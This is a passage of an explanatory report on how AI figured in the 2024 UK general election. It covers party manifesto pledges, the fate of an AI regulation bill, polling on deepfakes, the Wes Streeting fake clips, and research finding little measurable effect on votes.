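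Plaid Cymru, which won four seats, did not mention AI in its manifesto, according to both Gent and The Loop. Gent found this surprising because AI had been a major theme of a 2019 Welsh Government report on the future of work, and Welsh trade unions had raised concerns about AI earlier in 2024.

In Northern Ireland, the DUP, with five seats, had the most specific policies. Jason Tucker summarised them in an update to his article for The Loop because the party had published its manifesto late. The DUP wanted to use AI for economic growth but opposed plans to let AI developers scrape literature and works of art, a clearer position on copyright than Labour's or the Conservatives'. It also wanted stronger regulation to stop AI from undermining democracy, including through deepfakes.

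The DUP and Alliance, which won one seat, both discussed the danger to democracy. Tucker thought only the DUP had done so, but his comparison did not include Alliance. According to Gent, Alliance promised to demand "better regulation" of AI and social media, listed effects on democracy, work, the arts, the economy and public safety, and doubted that the sector could regulate itself. Gent mentions this doubt in connection with social media, but it could equally apply to frontier developers' voluntary commitments. Gent found that Sinn Féin, which won seven seats but does not take them up, left AI out of its manifesto.

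Neither reviewer reports that the SNP, the DUP or Alliance mentioned the AI Safety Institute or frontier AI. Their surveys do not cover the Social Democratic and Labour Party, the Ulster Unionists or Traditional Unionist Voice, three smaller Northern Ireland parties that won seats.

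## How did AI figure in the campaign?

AI policy played little part in the 2024 campaign, although most of the manifestos mentioned AI. Politicians and journalists worried more about how AI might affect the election, and many expected deepfakes to mislead voters on a large scale. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, later counted just 16 viral cases.

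### AI policy after Sunak called the election

Sunak called the election on 22 May, a day after the AI summit in Seoul opened. Parliament sat for the last time on 24 May and dissolved on 30 May. The main parties published their manifestos between 10 and 13 June.

Lord Holmes's bill, which fell when Parliament closed, would have created an AI authority to check whether existing regulators were dealing with AI and to look for gaps in the law. It would also have required businesses that used AI to appoint an officer responsible for it. The bill had cleared the Lords on 10 May, but the Commons had not debated it. Bills from backbench peers rarely become law without the government's support, which this one lacked, so it would probably have failed even without the election. Lord Holmes introduced it again in March 2025.

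In August 2023 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that, with an election expected in 2024, ministers needed to put AI legislation to Parliament in the next session, but they did not. The committee published its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), on 28 May and intended it for whoever won the election.

Six of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Greg Clark, were Conservatives, and the committee supported the sectoral approach. But it wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' existing powers and the companies' voluntary commitments proved insufficient. It also called on ministers to finish a review of gaps in regulators' powers, and described the £10 million set aside for regulators as "clearly insufficient" compared with even the UK revenues of leading AI developers. It said governments should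 not ignore the risk that AI might threaten human existence, but should concentrate on present problems.

Some developers had reportedly released models without letting the AI Safety Institute test them first, although they had agreed at Bletchley to allow this. The committee did not establish whether this was true, and called it a major concern "if accurate". Its statement on the report, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024), asked the next government to name any developer that had refused and to publish the developer's reasons. Neither the Conservative nor the Labour manifesto included this proposal. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the new government's reply in January 2025, more than seven months after the report.

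Peter Kyle made Labour's fullest campaign statement on frontier AI at London Tech Week on 12 June, the day before the party published its manifesto. *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety* (Davies, 2024) reports that Kyle said Labour would keep the Institute, put it "on a statutory footing", and pass a law requiring frontier AI companies to release their safety data. Kyle presented this requirement as a modest step that would hold companies to standards they had already accepted and apply the same standards to any new competitors.

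Davies's account does not make clear whether companies would have had to release the data to the public or only to the government, as Kyle had proposed in February. Most of the speech was about economic growth, and the manifesto spelled out neither pledge.

Sunak seems to have made little use of his record on AI. He may have mentioned the Bletchley summit or the Institute in a debate, speech or interview, but neither appears to have become one of his themes. His best-known claim from the first televised debate, on 4 June, was that Labour would raise taxes by £2,000 per household.

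### What voters thought about AI

Pollsters rarely asked whether AI would influence people's votes. In YouGov's regular tracker, respondents chose up to three of the most important issues facing the country from a fixed list that did not include AI, so the results could not show whether people were concerned about it. Ipsos's monthly survey of about 1,000 adults is a better test because interviewers ask people to name the most important issues facing Britain without suggesting any. During the campaign, the leading answers included the NHS, the economy and immigration, but not AI.

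In a YouGov poll in May 2024, 49% of respondents thought deepfake videos of politicians were likely to have a fair amount or a great deal of impact on the election. *The threat to democracy that wasn't?* (McLoughlin, 2024) reports this figure but does not give the sample size. In a survey that Ofcom commissioned in the week before the vote, 56% of respondents were concerned about the impact of deepfakes on the election, but 46% were unsure whether they had seen one, according to the *Briefing on the Elections Bill* by the fact-checking charity Full Fact.

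*The AI election that wasn't* (Margetts, 2024) cites a Turing Institute survey in which over 90% of respondents were concerned that deepfakes could increase distrust or manipulate public opinion, but only about 6% remembered seeing a political one. None of these polls shows that voters wanted rules for frontier AI, since someone could worry about deepfakes without having an opinion on who should test the most powerful models.

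### The fakes that spread

The recent cause of the fear was a recording that a pseudonymous account posted on X in October 2023, on the first day of Labour's conference, in which Starmer seemed to abuse his staff. The Record's *UK opposition leader targeted by AI-generated fake audio smear* reported that it had drawn more than 1.4 million views and that government and private analysts had judged it to be AI-generated. PoliticsHome reported that the Conservative MP Simon Clarke called the technology "a new threat to democracy". According to UKTN's *Did AI deepfakes actually impact the general election?* (2024), politicians, industry groups and the media were sure by the summer that 2024 would be the "AI election".

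The best-documented fakes of the campaign itself targeted Wes Streeting, Labour's shadow health secretary. He appeared on the BBC's Politics Live on 3 June. The next day Full Fact's *Clip supposedly showing Wes Streeting call Diane Abbott a ‘silly woman’* (2024) warned that someone had added those words to the footage to make him appear to insult Abbott, another Labour politician.

The BBC's *Labour's Wes Streeting among victims of deepfake smear network on X* traced the clip to a group of accounts that posted in support of left-leaning Labour politicians. When one account posted a fake, others vouched for it in the replies. One user posed as a floor manager on Politics Live and said the clip was real, while another claimed the BBC had withdrawn the episode, which might have discouraged people from checking. The network also shared a video in which Luke Akehurst, a Labour candidate in the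 north-east of England, appeared to call his future constituents "thick". The videos drew tens of thousands of views. X later suspended the account that had posted the "silly woman" clip.

A second fake of Streeting spread much further. In a recording that went viral hours before the polls opened, he seemed to swear at a member of the public who disagreed with him about the war in Gaza. It passed a million views, according to the BBC's *This wasn't the social media election everyone expected*, and another politician who at first thought it was real contacted him.

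The two clips of Streeting may not have been deepfakes. Southern (2024), in *Shitposting meets Generative Artificial Intelligence and ‘deep fakes’*, thinks that in both cases someone had simply done an impression of him, and Streeting himself called the second a "shallow fake". The maker of the Akehurst video used AI to move Akehurst's mouth, but the voice was again an impression. Southern criticised the BBC for treating jokes, crude edits and convincing deepfakes as the same thing. This criticism is fair about labels but less persuasive about harm, because a voter told the BBC that he had at first believed the "silly woman" clip could be real, and an impression can mislead people just as a synthetic voice can.

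Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, describes deepfake pornography of female politicians, many of whom said they felt distressed or sick. Both main parties had promised to ban the making of such images. Stockwell worries that more cases could deter women from standing for Parliament, which would seriously affect elections even if no voter changed sides.

### What researchers measured

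Stockwell's team at the Turing Institute studied the election through June and July 2024, mainly by monitoring published reports of how people were using AI. They confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). They found no conclusive evidence that such material had meaningfully affected any result that year. Stockwell says this is because there was little of it compared with other misleading content, such as false statements by politicians and influencers, and because the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them.

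Most of the viral fakes came from ordinary members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling, according to The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024). Suspected foreign operations relied more on an older method, in which automated accounts post thousands of comments to make a cause look popular. One operation with Russian links, CopyCop, did use chatbots to rewrite real news stories about Ukraine. But its operators left their instructions to the chatbot in many of the articles, few of which attracted much attention.

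The count of 16 could be too low or too high. Researchers cannot easily see what people share in private groups, as McLoughlin points out, so they may have missed some cases. But Stockwell cites the BBC's report on the Streeting network as evidence of deepfakes, so if Southern is right about the impressions, the 16 may include fakes made without AI. Other evidence also suggests that AI was a small part of the problem. Only 11% of the fact-checks in Logically Facts' *Unpacking the main U.K. election misinformation trends and narratives* concerned AI, deepfakes and new technology.

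The Electoral Commission, which oversees UK elections, surveyed the public after the vote. Of those who responded, 61% said they had seen misleading information about parties' policies and 52% about candidates. These figures cover every kind of misleading claim, and many, including the £2,000 tax figure, could be made without AI. Eighteen percent of respondents did not know whether they had seen or heard a deepfake. The Commission also found AI chatbots giving false information during the campaign, and the companies then removed most of that information.

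According to the UK government's *Electoral Commission’s reports on the 2024 elections* (2025), 83% of the public nevertheless had high confidence in the polls and 87% believed they were free from fraud and abuse, a marked increase since 2019.

Alarm about AI also did some damage. People on social media claimed that a Reform UK candidate did not exist, because software seemed to have altered his profile picture. He was real and received online abuse. Margetts found the hype about AI more worrying than anything AI had done in the campaign.

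### Did any of it change votes?

Neither the Turing Institute nor the Electoral Commission measured the effect of deepfakes on votes. A fake can change a vote only if someone sees it, believes it and then votes differently. View counts show at most how many people saw a fake, not how many of them could vote in the constituency concerned. Surveys miss people who were completely fooled, because they do not know they saw a deepfake. To measure an effect, researchers would need to compare people who saw a fake with similar people who did not.

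Fakes are very unlikely to have decided the national result, because Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats. Their effect on single constituencies is harder to judge. Streeting held Ilford North by 528 votes, so he would have lost if 265 of his voters had switched to the runner-up. He had already lost support there over Gaza, which was also the subject of the last fake. The recording did not change who won, but nobody knows how many votes, if any, he lost because of it. McLoughlin thought the case deserved more research.

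The 2024 findings are also a poor guide to later elections. McLoughlin suggested there were few deepfake videos partly because the technology could not yet make convincing ones. By December 2025, Smith and Maitland had found 73 TikTok accounts posting thousands of deepfakes of Starmer, apparently for money (*Thousands of TikTok Deepfakes Are Attacking UK's Prime Minister and Government*, 2025). Some had more than 500,000 views each. The Electoral Commission began a pilot scheme to detect political deepfakes before the May 2026 elections.

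### Campaigning with AI

Some people used AI openly and usefully in 2024. Fact-checkers used it to pick out the candidates' claims that most urgently needed checking, and a group called Campaign Lab built chatbots to train volunteers for door-to-door canvassing. The parties mostly avoided using AI to make pictures of their own candidates or their opponents.

The businessman Steve Endacott stood as an independent in Brighton Pavilion and used a chatbot called "AI Steve" as the face of his campaign. The chatbot recorded questions from the public, and volunteers helped turn them into policies. Endacott himself would have sat in Parliament if he had won. He received 179 votes, less than 0.5 per cent of the total.
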